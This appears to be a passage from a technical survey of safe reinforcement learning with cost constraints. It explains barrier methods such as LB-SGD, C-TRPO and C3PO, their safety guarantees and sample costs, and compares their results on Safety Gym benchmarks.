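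LB-SGD estimates the same kind of gradient as IPO. With hats for estimates, it is

g = ∇Ĵ − Σᵢ (μ/ŝᵢ) ∇Ĵ_Cᵢ.

IPO lets a standard optimizer set the size of its step along the barrier gradient, while LB-SGD computes a step size small enough that it cannot use up the constraint slack.

Assume for the moment that the slack s is known exactly. Let h be the length of the step, and let u be the size of the cost gradient's component along the step. Let M be a smoothness constant, an upper limit on how fast the gradients of reward and cost can change. The cost after the step is then at most

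J_C + u h + (M/2) h².

LB-SGD allows this increase to use up at most half the slack. The following length is short enough:

h ≤ s / (2u + √(sM)).

At the longest permitted h, the linear term u h equals s/2 times the fraction 2u/(2u + √(sM)). The curvature term is at most s/2 times the remaining fraction, √(sM)/(2u + √(sM)). Together they are at most s/2, so the new policy keeps at least half the slack of the old one and is strictly feasible if the old one was.

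A step can be safe and still too long to improve the barrier objective, because the barrier's gradient changes quickly near the limit. LB-SGD therefore also computes an upper limit on the barrier's local curvature,

M̂ = M + 10μ Σᵢ M/sᵢ + 8μ Σᵢ uᵢ²/sᵢ²,

and sets the step size to

α = min{ 1/M̂ , minᵢ sᵢ / [ (2uᵢ + √(sᵢM)) ‖g‖ ] }.

Reward and cost are straight lines in the ten-step example, so M = 0 and u = 1. The rule reduces to moving x by at most s/2, with a step size of at most s²/(8μ). With exact values and t = 20, training proceeds as follows:

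| Update | x | Slack | What limits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | half the slack |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | half the slack |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | half the slack |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | both limits coincide |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | curvature of the barrier |
| 10 | 1.934 | 0.066 | curvature of the barrier |
| 20 | 1.947 | 0.053 | curvature of the barrier |

With the fixed step of 0.1, the iterate took 22 updates to peak at 1.96, slightly beyond the barrier optimum. LB-SGD covers most of the distance in four updates and then approaches 1.95 from below. It also cannot repeat the jump to 2.006, because its step is at most half the slack for any t.

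### Replacing the unknown slack with a cautious estimate

When the slack is estimated from samples, LB-SGD replaces s with a lower confidence bound and u with an upper confidence bound. If each bound fails with probability δ, Usmanova and colleagues add the failure probabilities over m constraints and T updates and conclude that all iterates are feasible with probability at least 1 − mTδ.

Long training runs need stricter bounds for this reason. With one constraint, 10,000 updates and a total failure probability of 5 percent, δ is 0.000005. Under a normal approximation, this δ corresponds to 4.4 standard errors instead of three, which requires about 12,000 episodes per update at x = 1.95.

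If the batch is too small, the lower bound on the slack reaches zero, the permitted step shrinks to zero and training stalls. As long as the confidence bounds are valid, a shortage of data therefore stops progress before it makes the policy unsafe.

In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues add a simpler safeguard to the gradient. They replace every slack estimate below a small constant *a* with *a*, which keeps the implied multiplier positive and caps it at μ/*a*. The formula matches the gradient of a relaxed barrier in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, which is logarithmic when the slack exceeds *a* and linear below that. The cap makes the update computable for any batch but does not make the resulting policy feasible.

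### Why the slack does not keep halving

A slack that halves at every update never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to measure. The convergence proof therefore needs a positive lower bound on the slack. Usmanova and colleagues show that, with high probability, every constraint's slack stays above cμ, where c is a positive constant that depends on the problem.

The slack has a floor because the barrier gradient grows as the slack shrinks. Once the slack falls below some fraction of μ, the barrier gradient outweighs the reward gradient and pushes the policy back from the limit. With several constraints, this push can increase one slack while reducing another, so the proof tracks the product of all the small slacks and shows that an update near the limit does not reduce that product.

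This argument works only if, near the limit, some single direction lowers every nearly exhausted cost at once. This is an extended form of the Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification, a standard regularity condition in optimization. It fails if two constraints conflict. For example, a thermostat whose upper and lower temperature limits are very close together might have almost no slack in either, and any change that increases the slack in one would reduce it in the other. A single constraint avoids such conflicts, but its cost gradient must still not vanish near the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example where the condition does not hold and the slack can shrink to the order of e^(−1/μ), which is about two billionths for μ = 0.05.

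The floor also determines how much data each update needs. A cost estimate with standard error σ/√n produces an error of roughly μσ/(s²√n) in the implied multiplier, which becomes σ/(μ√n) when the slack equals μ. The convergence proof requires a total gradient error of at most μ/4. In the ten-step example with μ = 0.05, bringing even one standard error down to that level takes about four million episodes per update. The batch size grows as μ⁻⁴, so halving μ multiplies it by 16.

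For general nonconvex problems, Usmanova and colleagues also need up to about μ⁻³ updates, because each update is guaranteed to improve the barrier objective only by order μ³. Setting μ to the desired accuracy ε gives a total of about ε⁻⁷ measurements. They compare this with the known minimum of ε⁻⁴ for finding a stationary point without constraints, and attribute the extra factor of ε⁻³ to the safety requirement.

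### LB-SGD on simulated robots

Earlier safe optimization algorithms often fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the unknown functions, and the computation becomes slow as the number of parameters grows. With the same number of measurements on a 20-parameter test problem, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, a Gaussian-process method designed for higher dimensions, took 1,038 seconds. LB-SGD builds no global model, so it may find only a local optimum in a nonconvex problem.

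Usmanova and colleagues then tested LB-SGD on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without touching obstacles. They used an existing agent, LAMBDA, which learns a model of its surroundings from camera images and improves its policy, which had about 588,400 parameters, on episodes generated by that model. LAMBDA normally handles the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian (a primal-dual method with an added penalty term), which they replaced with LB-SGD.

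In the experiment, the agent first learned to reach a large goal area, and then the area became smaller. Usmanova and colleagues checked that, without further training, the policy from the easy task remained safe on the harder one, although it earned less reward than it could have. They then continued training with each method on three robots, with five random seeds per robot.

With the augmented Lagrangian, cost rose rapidly on all three robots as soon as the new task began, because the multiplier from the easy task no longer fitted and had to adjust. With LB-SGD, the agents stayed safe after the change, but their final policies earned slightly less reward. CPO, trained separately on each task for 10 million steps (100 million for the most demanding robot), earned reasonable rewards but failed to satisfy the constraint on any task with any robot.

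Unlike the IPO experiments, this result gives direct evidence about violations during training. It does not test the theorem, because the learned model gives biased estimates of reward and cost, and Usmanova and colleagues state that their assumptions about measurement errors do not hold in this setting. The safe starting policy also came from a previous training stage, so the result concerns safe adaptation to a new task rather than safe learning from scratch.

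### From stationary points to nearly optimal policies

The general theory of LB-SGD guarantees a policy at which the barrier gradient is small. In reinforcement learning, such a policy may still perform poorly, since Bhandari and Russo's two-state example has a zero gradient at the worst policy in its class. Ni and Kamgarpour rule this out for CMDPs under conditions on the policy class. They prove a property called gradient dominance, which here means that a small barrier gradient implies a small loss of reward.

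The resulting bound on lost reward, with its terms for the barrier weight, the policy class and the gradient, appeared in the discussion of IPO. The proof compares the current policy π with the best feasible policy π_best. A standard identity in reinforcement learning expresses the difference in reward through advantages: one averages the advantage under π of the actions that π_best takes, and divides by 1 − γ. The same identity holds for each cost. Adding the costs with the implied multipliers μ/sᵢ as weights gives

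J(π_best) − J(π) + Σᵢ μ [ sᵢ(π_best) − sᵢ(π) ] / sᵢ(π) = A / (1 − γ),

where A is the average of the combined advantages.

Since π_best is feasible, its slack is never negative, so each fraction in the sum is at least −1. The reward gap is therefore at most mμ + A/(1 − γ). To show that A is small when the barrier gradient is small, Ni and Kamgarpour approximate the advantages by the changes in action probabilities that the policy's parameters can produce. The part of A that these changes can express is at most a constant times the size of the barrier gradient. At a stationary point, that part is zero, and only mμ and the approximation error remain in the bound.

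Gradient dominance also guarantees faster progress, because a large remaining gap now implies a large gradient. Each update closes a share of the gap proportional to μ², so the number of updates falls from about μ⁻³ to about μ⁻², up to a logarithmic factor. Each update uses about μ⁻⁴ episodes, which leads to the main result that, with about ε⁻⁶ samples, LB-SGD keeps every iterate feasible with high probability and its final policy is within about ε of the best feasible reward, apart from an error due to the policy class.

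The algorithm stops when the estimated gradient is at most μ/2. The estimate's error is at most μ/4, so the true gradient is at most 3μ/4 when the algorithm stops. The guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns, so there is no need to average or mix stored iterates.

### What the agent must estimate and what the theorem assumes

Ni and Kamgarpour estimate each cost and its gradient from n episodes that begin from the agent's normal starting conditions and stop after H steps, so they do not assume a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. The cost estimate is the discounted total per episode, averaged over the episodes. For the gradient, they multiply the discounted cost at each step by the sum of the derivatives of the log-probabilities of all actions up to that step, add these products within each episode, and average over the episodes.

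Stopping early creates a bias of at most γ^H/(1 − γ) in the estimated value. This falls so quickly with H that the episodes need to grow only logarithmically. The random error is more expensive. With probability 1 − δ it is at most

√2 · √ln(2/δ) / [ √n (1 − γ) ]

for costs between −1 and 1, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

The theorem depends on five conditions:

| Condition | Purpose in the proof | Where it holds or fails |
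|---|---|---|
| the log-probabilities have bounded first and second derivatives | limits curvature and sampling error | holds for softmax policies and for Gaussian policies with clipped actions |
| a known starting policy has positive slack | makes the first iterate feasible | depends on prior knowledge of the task |
| near the limit, one direction lowers all nearly exhausted costs | keeps the slack above cμ | fails when constraints conflict |
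| the policy stays sensitive to its parameters | makes a small gradient imply a small loss | holds for Gaussian policies; softmax policies must stay away from deterministic choices |
| the policy class can approximate the advantages | limits the error from the policy class | the error is zero for a softmax policy over a finite table and falls as the class becomes richer |

The sensitivity condition requires the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix to stay above a fixed positive number. This matrix measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the action probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest confining softmax parameters to a bounded region, so that no action's probability can approach zero or one. But this region may exclude the best policy if that policy is nearly deterministic.

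A longer horizon requires smaller steps because it raises the bound on curvature, M. For a softmax policy, M = 2/(1 − γ)², which is about 22 at γ = 0.7 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. With a slack of 0.05, the longest step the safety rule can allow falls from about 0.05 to less than 0.002. When M is unknown, one can estimate it from sampled episodes, but the safety guarantee then also depends on that estimate.

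The rate ε⁻⁶ means that halving the tolerated loss multiplies the sample count by 64. The bound also contains the factor (1 − γ) to the power −(10 + 12m), which is already 10²² for one constraint and γ = 0.9. This worst-case bound describes how the sample count grows but does not predict how many episodes a real task needs. It is so large, however, that the theorem's guarantee does not cover the batch sizes people use in practice.

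### Feasible policies with costly episodes

The guarantee covers only the expected cost of each iterate, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. At x = 1.95 in the ten-step example, a batch of 5,650 episodes is large enough to make the slack equal to three standard errors, but about 1,700 of those episodes would be over the limit.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. If it measures wear or energy use, the average over many episodes may be what matters. If exceeding the limit once destroys the robot, keeping every iterate feasible gives little protection, and collecting large batches to estimate the slack exposes the robot to that danger thousands of times.

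### A small test of the adaptive step

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a 6-by-6 grid. An agent earns 1 per step after reaching a goal cell and incurs a penalty of 10 whenever it enters one of two marked strips. Each move has a 0.1 probability of going in a random direction other than the one chosen. The expected penalty from each strip, discounted with γ = 0.7, may not exceed 2.

The experiments compared LB-SGD with IPO and RPG-PD, the damped primal-dual algorithm from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. LB-SGD and IPO used μ = 0.01 and 3,000 episodes per update. RPG-PD used 800 episodes for its gradient estimates and trained against slightly stricter limits.

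All three algorithms stayed within the limits in the reported comparison of ten independent runs. IPO and RPG-PD did so only after their step sizes were tuned manually, since larger steps could violate the limits. LB-SGD computed its step sizes from the data. Well-tuned IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the optimal reward, because LB-SGD takes more cautious steps. However, tuning IPO involves trial runs that may be unsafe, so its advantage is greatest where a simulator is available.

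After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. Ni and Kamgarpour conclude that LB-SGD is more sample-efficient. This conclusion is weaker than it appears because LB-SGD used larger batches, so its 4,000 updates took 12 million episodes, compared with 3.2 million for RPG-PD.

They also acknowledge that estimation errors may occasionally cause any of the three algorithms to produce an infeasible policy. Their implementation then returns to an earlier iterate, collects more episodes and takes a smaller step. The theorem allows for rare failures, and the batch size of 3,000 episodes is a practical choice rather than the number its proof prescribes.

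### Attempts to reduce the number of samples

Barrier methods need many measurements mainly because they divide by a small estimated slack, so one option is to return to a multiplier. *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (2025) criticizes LB-SGD for needing on the order of ε⁻⁴ measurements per update and points out that gradients of the Lagrangian are much less sensitive to noise. Its algorithm alternates between updating a multiplier and solving the optimization problem for that multiplier, while keeping all iterates safe. Safe training can therefore use an explicit multiplier, at least when there is a single smooth constraint.

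*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) studies a related problem in which the agent tries to visit as varied a set of states as possible while respecting constraints. Its penalty method also needs about ε⁻⁶ samples. The paper suggests that adaptive penalties and variance reduction, which reuses earlier data to make gradient estimates less noisy, could lower this number, but leaves the proof to future work. Ni and Kamgarpour also suggest variance reduction for LB-SGD. They leave open whether the large number of samples is due to the algorithm and its analysis or to the requirement to explore safely.

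*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantee to human feedback. Its algorithm uses a log barrier, but instead of estimating gradients directly, it tries small random changes to the policy's parameters. These altered policies also act during training, so the theorem covers them too. With high probability, every iterate has a slack of at least cμ and every altered policy has at least half that. Because these lower bounds stay the same throughout training, the user can fix the batch sizes in advance.

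### The need for a safe first policy

LB-SGD's feasibility guarantee for each iterate depends on the previous iterate being feasible, so the first policy must already have positive slack. Among the seven algorithms that Ni and Kamgarpour compared, only LB-SGD has this requirement. The requirement follows from their definition of safe exploration, which counts the initial policy as an iterate, so no later algorithm can meet that definition from an unsafe start.

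Sometimes a safe policy is obvious. In the ten-step example it is x = 0, and a mobile robot can often stand still. In other tasks, finding one takes work. On Point-Gather, a random policy starts well over the limit. In the heat-pump study from Brussels, no policy had positive slack, so no valid starting policy existed.

A strictly feasible policy must also be shown to be feasible. If its slack is small, this takes as many episodes as checking any other iterate near the limit, and those episodes all run before anyone knows whether the policy is safe.

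## Barrier methods that can recover from an infeasible policy

Ni and Kamgarpour's safety guarantee requires a feasible initial policy, but a neural network with random weights is often infeasible. In Point-Gather, under the main limit used by Liu and colleagues, a random policy has a slack of about −0.7. With t = 20, the implied multiplier is 0.05/(−0.7), or about −0.07, so an unmodified update would slightly reward the agent for hitting bombs. Training from an infeasible policy therefore needs an extra rule.

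### The cap in OmniSafe's version of IPO

The IPO code in OmniSafe caps the implied multiplier. At each update it computes

λ = κ / (d − J_C + 10⁻⁸),

where κ is the barrier weight, J_C is the measured average cost per episode, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. If λ is negative or larger than a preset maximum P, the program sets λ = P. It then trains PPO on the combined advantage (A − λ A_C)/(1 + λ), where A and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost.

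The multiplier therefore equals P outside the limit and in a strip of width κ/P just inside it. Like the cap that Usmanova and colleagues use, this in effect extends the log barrier as a straight line, here with slope P. An infeasible policy is now pushed strongly toward lower cost. With P = 5, for instance, the cost advantage has five sixths of the total weight.

The cap also makes the penalty finite, so an update can raise the objective and still end outside the limit. The uncapped barrier prevents this because every infeasible policy scores minus infinity. In the ten-step example with t = 20 and P = 5, jumping from the cautious policy at x = 0 to a violating one at x = 2.2 raises the capped objective from 0.035 to about 0.92.

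Whether the m/t bound still holds depends on the size of P. If the implied multiplier at the barrier optimum is below P, that optimum lies in the logarithmic part, and the cap does not move it in a concave problem. In the example, the multiplier there is 1, so a cap of 5 leaves x at 1.95. But if each risky action earned 10 instead of 1, the agent would gain 10 and lose at most 5 per action, and x would rise to 10. The user therefore has to choose P larger than the multiplier, which is not known in advance.

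Belouadah and colleagues used OmniSafe for the tests in which IPO ended over the limit on eight of nine tasks, so they evaluated this capped method. In a problem like the Brussels house, where no policy has positive slack, the cap would apply at every update, and training would use a fixed penalty P throughout.

### Extending the barrier past the limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, build the straight line into the barrier itself. For a slack s, the penalty they subtract from the reward is

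−(1/t) log s  if s ≥ 1/t²

−t s + (2/t) log t + 1/t  if s < 1/t².

The two pieces have the same value and slope at s = 1/t², so the function is smooth on both sides of the limit. Its implied multiplier rises to t and stays there. OmniSafe's rule behaves the same way with κ = 1/t and P = t, but here the single constant t sets both the barrier weight and the cap.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why clipping the barrier's value does not work. If the penalty is capped at 10, for example, it is flat wherever it has reached 10, so its gradient there is zero and it no longer pushes the policy to reduce the violation. Capping the slope avoids this because the penalty keeps growing with the violation.

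*Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024), a trajectory optimization method, extends the barrier with a quadratic instead of a straight line once the slack *s* falls below a chosen value *a*. The implied multiplier there is (μ/*a*)(2 − *s*/*a*), so it keeps rising as the violation grows. The table compares the extensions for a barrier weight μ of 0.05 and *a* = 0.01. Its last row uses the starting slack on Point-Gather.

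| Slack | Plain log barrier | Capped at 5 | Linear extension, t = 20 | Quadratic extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0025 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 8.75 |
| 0 | undefined | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| −0.7 | −0.07 | 5 | 20 | 360 |

The quadratic version does not require guessing the largest multiplier, because its push back toward the limit always becomes strong enough at some finite violation. The policy may still settle outside the limit. For example, if each risky action earned 15, x would settle 0.01 above the limit.

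### CSAC-LB: a penalty that begins at the limit

Zhang and colleagues' CSAC-LB adds the linear extension to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data that earlier policies collected. A second network, the cost critic, predicts the future cost of each action, and CSAC-LB applies the penalty to this prediction instead of to a batch average.

The algorithm shifts the barrier from its original position, however. Zhang and colleagues give it a slack of 1 whenever the predicted cost is within the limit, which removes its gradient there, and a slack of 1 − e when the cost exceeds the limit by e. The multiplier is therefore zero inside the limit, jumps to 1/t at the limit, and rises to t as e grows.

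This penalizes violations but no longer keeps the policy away from the limit. Zhang and colleagues use t = 2 in their experiments. With this penalty on the expected cost in the ten-step example, the multiplier is 1/(2(1 − e)) for an excess e below 0.75. It reaches 1 at e = 0.5, so even with exact gradients, training settles at x = 2.5, 25% over the limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute fast recovery to exponential growth in the penalty, but with t = 2 the multiplier never exceeds 2, and the penalty grows linearly beyond e = 0.75.

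They also state, without proof, that the gap between the constrained optimum and the optimum of their objective is at most 0. This holds as a bound on lost reward because policies within the limit incur no penalty, so the best value of the penalized objective is at least the best feasible reward. The bound does not restrict how far the policy can exceed the limit.

CSAC-LB was more reliable than its baselines in experiments. On the PointGoal task from Safety Gym, WCSAC, a risk-averse Lagrangian method, and SAC with a fixed penalty had fewer violations than CSAC-LB over 3 million steps and five seeds, but their robots stayed where they started. SAC with a learned multiplier found a good policy but later got worse. Violations were rare in its data, so the multiplier fell close to zero in many runs. CSAC-LB reached a similar return without the decline because its penalty depends only on the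 current cost prediction.

In the other task, a simulated four-legged Unitree A1 robot had to save energy while keeping its speed within 20 percent of 0.375 or 0.9 meters per second. Only CSAC-LB learned both speeds, walking at the slower one and galloping at the faster one. Its policy was also the only one that worked on a physical robot without further training, although the real robot could not accelerate as well as the simulated one.

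None of this shows that training is safe, and Zhang and colleagues say that CSAC-LB does not aim for zero violations during learning. They want the agent to explore near the limit so that the cost critic is trained on examples from both sides of it. In the journal version, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train two cost critics and use the higher prediction to guard against underestimated costs.

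### C-TRPO: a barrier inside the distance

A penalty in the objective either biases the final policy toward caution, as in IPO, or lets it settle outside the limit, as in the example above. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) avoids both problems by leaving the objective unchanged. Its method, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), builds the barrier into the distance measure that limits each policy update.

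TRPO's trust region is the set of policies within a distance δ of the current one. C-TRPO keeps TRPO's rule but changes the distance:

D_KL + β D_B ≤ δ.

D_KL is TRPO's usual divergence, and β sets the strength of the barrier term D_B. Let s be the current slack, and let f be the fraction of it that the new policy is predicted to use up. If the barrier is logarithmic,

D_B = −f − log(1 − f).

Using 10 percent of the slack adds about 0.005 to the distance, using half adds 0.19, and using 90 percent adds 1.40. Using all of it would make the distance infinite.

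With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the barrier term allows each update to use at most 13.5 percent of the remaining slack. If every update in the ten-step example is as large as permitted and D_KL is negligible, x reaches 1.89 after 20 updates and 1.994 after 40. Each new trust region is measured from the current policy, so the largest x that the barrier term permits rises with each update and approaches 2, whereas IPO with t = 20 stops at 1.95.

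C-TRPO has no learned multiplier, but one can read an implied multiplier from its update. C-TRPO approximates the distance by a quadratic function whose matrix is

F + k g gᵀ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, g is the gradient of the cost, and k is β/s² for the logarithmic barrier. The update multiplies the reward gradient ∇J by the inverse of this matrix. The result has the same direction as a TRPO step on ∇J − λg with

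λ = k gᵀF⁻¹∇J / (1 + k gᵀF⁻¹g).

In a simplified version of the ten-step example, where all the gradients and F equal 1, λ is k/(1 + k). With β = 1, λ is 0.5 at a slack of 1 and 0.99 at a slack of 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the policy nears the limit. Because λ never exceeds 1, the barrier slows the policy's approach without pushing it back. It slows only the component of the policy's movement that changes the cost, so the policy can still move freely along the limit.

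### What the safety theorem for C-TRPO covers

With exact values, every trust region contains only feasible policies, so training that starts from a feasible policy never violates the constraints. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, training stays feasible and converges to the best feasible reward, provided the problem has finitely many states and actions and the policy class can represent every policy.

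The practical algorithm predicts a new policy's cost from the current policy's data, so a policy that looks feasible may exceed the limit. The worst-case bound on the prediction error is tighter than CPO's because the barrier term further restricts D_KL. As β goes to zero, the update becomes that of CPO, where the constraint affects the update only when a single step could reach the limit.

The experiments also replace the logarithm by the function x log x, which performed better. The barrier term is then

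D_B = s [ f + (1 − f) log(1 − f) ].

It equals s when a step uses all the slack, so it is finite up to the predicted limit and infinite beyond it. Once the slack is below δ/β, the barrier term alone no longer prevents a step from using all the slack. The update still rejects policies whose predicted cost is over the limit, but it no longer leaves a margin for errors in that prediction.

### Recovery with hysteresis

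C-TRPO's barrier term is undefined for infeasible policies, so when the policy is infeasible, the algorithm ignores the reward and runs TRPO to minimize the cost. If it resumed optimizing the reward as soon as the cost fell below the limit, a run that started with an infeasible policy could get stuck.

The formula for the logarithmic barrier suggests why, since the distance also increases when a step lowers the cost. With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, one update can enlarge the slack by at most about 15 percent. A policy that has just become feasible again with a slack of 0.01 can therefore barely raise or lower its cost in one update, even if much better policies lie further inside the feasible region. A small estimation error can also make it infeasible again.

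Milosevic and colleagues add hysteresis by using different thresholds for entering and leaving recovery. Recovery begins when the cost exceeds the limit and ends only when the cost has fallen to 80 percent of the limit. For a limit of 25, the algorithm reduces the cost until it reaches 20, then resumes reward steps until the cost exceeds 25 again.

This allows training to start from an infeasible policy, but every iterate violates a constraint until the policy first becomes feasible, and updates during recovery don't aim to improve reward. The method becomes a switching method whenever its barrier fails, so its safety in practice depends on both the barrier and the rule that alternates between reward and cost.

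Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms, including IPO, CPO and versions of PPO and TRPO with learned multipliers. They used four locomotion and four navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with 10 million steps and five seeds for each. They also measured violations during training using the strong regret, which they call cost regret.

Unlike CPO, C-TRPO finished with an aggregate cost within the limit, and its return was competitive with the best algorithms. Its cost regret was notably lower than that of the other high-return methods. TRPO with a learned multiplier also finished within the limit, but it oscillated more during training and had a higher cost regret. P3O, a penalty method based on PPO, had a lower cost regret than C-TRPO but earned less reward because it finished far below the limit.

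This is direct evidence that the method reduces violations during training, though not that it eliminates them. Ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, indicated that both the modified distance and the hysteresis contributed. Raising β above 1 began to reduce the return, partly because the estimated barrier term is noisy.

### C3PO: the same allowance in a PPO loss

C-TRPO uses TRPO's second-order update, which requires a lot of computation. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (C3PO), by the same researchers, approximates this update with an extra term in PPO's loss. The derivation first sets separate limits on the two parts of the distance, D_B ≤ δ_B and D_KL ≤ δ_KL.

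For steps that raise the cost, the logarithmic D_B depends only on f and always increases with it. Limiting D_B is therefore the same as limiting f to some number w between 0 and 1, which solves

−w − log(1 − w) = δ_B.

If A_C is the predicted change in cost, the barrier condition is A_C ≤ w s, so an update may use at most a fixed fraction w of the slack s. Milosevic and colleagues set w directly to 0.05, which corresponds to a δ_B of about 0.0013.

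The next step replaces this condition with a penalty, κ max(0, A_C − w s), where κ is now the penalty's slope. In a concave problem, the penalty gives the same solution as the condition if κ is larger than the condition's Lagrange multiplier, because going over the allowance then adds more to the penalty than to the objective. κ doesn't need to equal the multiplier for the solution to lie exactly at the allowance, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn the multiplier.

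The last step extends the formula to negative slack. If the cost is 30 and the limit is 25, then w s is −0.25, which would require the policy to remove only 5 percent of its excess. C3PO instead uses the smaller of s and w s, so the policy must remove all of it. The complete loss is

L_C3PO = max(0, A_C,clip − min(s, w s)),

where A_C,clip is the predicted change in cost with PPO's clipping applied. Training minimizes PPO's usual loss plus κ L_C3PO. For w = 0.05 and a limit of 25, the penalty begins at these points:

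| Current cost | Slack | Predicted change in cost without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | a rise of up to 1 |
| 20 | 5 | a rise of up to 0.25 |
| 24 | 1 | a rise of up to 0.05 |
| 30 | −5 | a fall of at least 5 |

When the policy's cost exceeds the limit, C3PO's loss is the same as P3O's. OmniSafe's P3O code also uses this form, penalizing the sum of the predicted change in cost and the current excess whenever that sum is positive. When the cost is below the limit, P3O lets a step use all the slack, which corresponds to w = 1. C3PO has no recovery phase, so an infeasible policy continues to learn from the reward while the penalty pushes its cost down.

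As with OmniSafe's cap, the finite slope κ means a policy can remain infeasible if exceeding the allowance earns more than κ in reward per unit of cost. The proof that the penalty is exact assumes a concave reward and a convex cost, and it does not cover errors in A_C.

### The central path

C3PO is named after the central path, the curve that the optimum of a barrier problem traces as the barrier weight μ falls to zero. In the ten-step example, the optimum is x = 2 − μ, so the path runs from x = 0 at μ = 2, through x = 1 at μ = 1, to the best feasible policy at x = 2. IPO aims for one point on this path, while the textbook barrier method follows the path toward x = 2.

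C-TRPO follows a similar path without a schedule. For finitely many states and actions, and in the limit of infinitely small steps, its policy after training time τ is the one that maximizes

J(π) − (1/τ) D(π, π_0),

where D is the barrier-based distance from the initial policy π_0. The weight 1/τ falls as training continues, so the bias disappears. C3PO imitates this by allowing each update a fixed share of the remaining slack. With w = 0.05 and exact predictions, x in the ten-step example passes IPO's resting point of 1.95 after 72 updates and continues toward 2.

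The one-parameter example cannot show why the path to the limit matters, because it has only one path. With many parameters, a policy can reach the limit in many places. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a neural-network policy that reaches it too early may settle in a local optimum with low reward. If so, approaching the limit from inside the feasible region could improve both safety and reward. They illustrate this with a drawing and selected learning curves, since their theory covers only the finite case.

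### Results for C3PO

Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on the same eight tasks as C-TRPO, with 10 million steps, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The penalty slope κ reached 30 on a linear schedule. The table gives the average return and cost at the end of training.

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O | PPO, learned multiplier | PPO, PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,019 / 13.2 | 3,106 / 25.1 | 3,122 / 21.2 | 3,210 / 28.9 | 3,205 / 26.2 |
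| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 2,841 / 12.1 | 2,824 / 23.1 | 3,020 / 27.0 | 3,033 / 23.2 | 3,036 / 26.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 | 5,569 / 16.2 | 5,492 / 4.2 | 5,814 / 12.7 | 5,877 / 20.3 |
| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1,696 / 25.7 | 1,633 / 14.6 | 240 / 38.8 | 1,657 / 18.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 1.1 / 33.5 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 0.3 / 39.2 | −1.2 / 23.8 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 6.1 / 21.8 |
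| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 30.9 / 31.7 | 8.1 / 33.3 |
| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 28.9 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 0.6 / 18.2 | 1.0 / 22.8 |

C3PO ended within the limit on six tasks and exceeded it on CarButton and PointGoal, by 114 and 52 percent. Only PPO with a PID multiplier met the limit on CarButton, and its return was negative. Four of the other methods in the table met the limit on PointGoal. On Hopper and PointPush, C3PO had the highest return of the methods that met the limit.

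Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C3PO consistently gets higher reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods while adhering more strictly to the cost limits, but the individual results are more mixed. P3O got higher reward than C3PO on three of the four locomotion tasks, but slightly exceeded the limit on one of them. C3PO's clearest advantage was on RacecarCircle, where P3O got almost no reward. P2BPO, another penalty method, which replaces the sharp corner in P3O's penalty with a smooth curve, exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks and reached a cost of 125 on CarButton.

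The low final costs on several tasks may also mean that C3PO was still approaching the limit when training ended. On Humanoid, its final cost was 1.2, against a limit of 25, and its return was lower than that of every other method in the table. A small w slows the approach, so a fixed training run can end before the policy uses the slack that, in theory, eventually becomes available.

The evidence for safety during learning is weaker for C3PO than for C-TRPO. In the selected learning curves, C3PO's policies stay feasible for most of training, but the benchmark reports only final returns and costs, not cost regret. Milosevic and colleagues designed C3PO mainly for training in simulation, where violations are acceptable as long as the final policy meets the limit.

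## Switching between reward steps and cost steps

C-TRPO stops optimizing reward whenever its policy is infeasible and lowers the cost instead. Switching methods alternate like this throughout training, without a barrier or a learned multiplier. Each update follows the reward gradient or the cost gradient, depending on the latest cost estimate.

### From convex optimization to CRPO

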